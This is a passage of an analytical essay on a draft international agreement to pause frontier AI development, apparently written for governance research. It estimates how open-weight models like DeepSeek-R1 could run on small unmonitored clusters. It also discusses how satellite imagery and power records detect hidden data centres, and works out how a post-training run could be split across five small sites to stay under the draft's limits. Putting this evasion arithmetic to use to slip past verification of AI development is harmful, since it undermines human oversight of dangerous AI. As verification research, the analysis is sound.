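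Scher and colleagues judged safety by the models and algorithms of mid-2025, and expected that models trained under the general limit with those algorithms would not be dangerous. They thought the agreement would probably be enough if governments adopted it soon, but warned that delay could change this. They also wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research.

By late 2026, it was much harder to assume that existing models couldn't do this work. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, calls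 METR's report substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away unless someone slows development.

AI has not yet fully automated research, though Lifland forecasts that it will. Anthropic's researchers can test a model's suggestions in large experiments. Under the draft agreement, the same models would have much less compute for experiments, so they would probably speed up research less.

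But Scher and colleagues said an agreement must control inference once AI can substantially automate AI development. METR's estimate suggests that Anthropic's models have reached or are close to that point. Countries that signed the draft today would therefore need to add rules on how people use the strongest existing models, or take those models out of service.

Claude could be withdrawn because Anthropic keeps the weights on servers it controls, but DeepSeek-R1 could not, because its weights are public. R1's 671 billion total parameters take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each, which fits within the 1,280 gigabytes of memory on 16 H100s. The draft would therefore let people run R1 on an unmonitored cluster of that size.

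R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so generating each token takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. At 10% of peak speed, the 16 chips could process about 1.8 billion tokens a day. That is enough for about 37 attempts at a hacking task at AISI's budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, although processing long texts would reduce the number. The same cluster could post-train a released model, and would reach the 10²³ FLOP cap in about 73 days under the draft's assumptions.

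AI agents could also make the research ban harder to enforce. If they did much of the work, a secret project would need fewer skilled people, and fewer people would know enough to report it. The agents could test their ideas in training runs below 10²² FLOP, which need no approval, but a method that works at that scale may not work as well on a larger model.

A ban on training would still reduce what inference can add. AISI found that extra tokens helped recent models much more than older ones, and a halt would prevent newer models. Users would have to rely on better scaffolds and more compute for existing models. Compute could keep growing, because the draft allows chip factories to keep producing if officials can track every new chip.

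### Finding undeclared chips

The draft gives countries 120 days to declare every cluster above 16 H100s or the equivalent and move it into a monitored facility. Inspectors would then need to find any undeclared clusters. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Officials could probably trace many of the rest, but *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

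Finding a hidden facility gets much harder as it shrinks. The last column shows how long the RL run in the worked budget would take at 10% of peak speed:

| H100s or equivalent | Visible signs | Detection without deliberate hiding | Time for the RL run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large building and power supply | Easy | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts of power, with cooling towers or large chillers | Mostly possible | 27 hours |
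| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much harder | 11 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | Infeasible from outside appearance | 16 weeks |

A pretraining run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about as long as the RL run, because pretraining uses chips more efficiently. Under Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 1,000 H100s could finish it in 12 days. A cluster too small to detect reliably could therefore violate even the draft's general training limit.

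Cooling equipment is the best clue in satellite images. A facility with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but it produces enough heat to need cooling towers or large chillers. In the US, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a tower beside such a small building looks suspicious. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample, but missed all four smaller ones.

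Electricity records become less useful in the same way. Researchers estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A facility with 100 H100s uses about 0.1 megawatts, as do many ordinary businesses. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use power steadily, so even a large, steady load doesn't prove that a site is running AI.

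All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If someone is, *How to Catch a GPU* can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. The 10,000-chip figure relies on only one public study, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Scher and colleagues are similarly optimistic about finding 10,000 chips and unsure about 1,000, and they expect fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

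Better algorithms would make detection harder each year. If the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps falling threefold a year, a project that needs 10,000 chips today would need 1,000 in about two years and 100 in about four.

A country could also divide a large project among many small sites. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines this possibility. The draft always forbade connecting small clusters to train a model together, but inspectors who found one site might be unable to prove it belonged to a network.

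MIRI responded by limiting each unmonitored site's memory as well as its speed. The 80-gigabyte version of Nvidia's older A100 has as much memory as an H100 but runs at about a third of the speed. Under the original limit, a site could hold 50 A100s with a total of 4,000 gigabytes of memory. The new limit of 1,280 gigabytes allows only 16. MIRI's simulations suggest that this nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. An evader would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and MIRI thinks such a network is very unlikely to stay secret.

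Post-training needs far fewer sites. Five clusters of 16 H100s could complete the RL run in the worked budget in about 20 weeks, with four generating rollouts and one updating the weights. If the run had 10,000 steps, each would take about 20 minutes. At 10 gigabits per second, well below the draft's limit of 25, sending the 30-billion-parameter model's 60 gigabytes of weights to the other four sites would take just over three minutes. Every site would stay within the speed and memory limits, and a handful of technicians could run all five.
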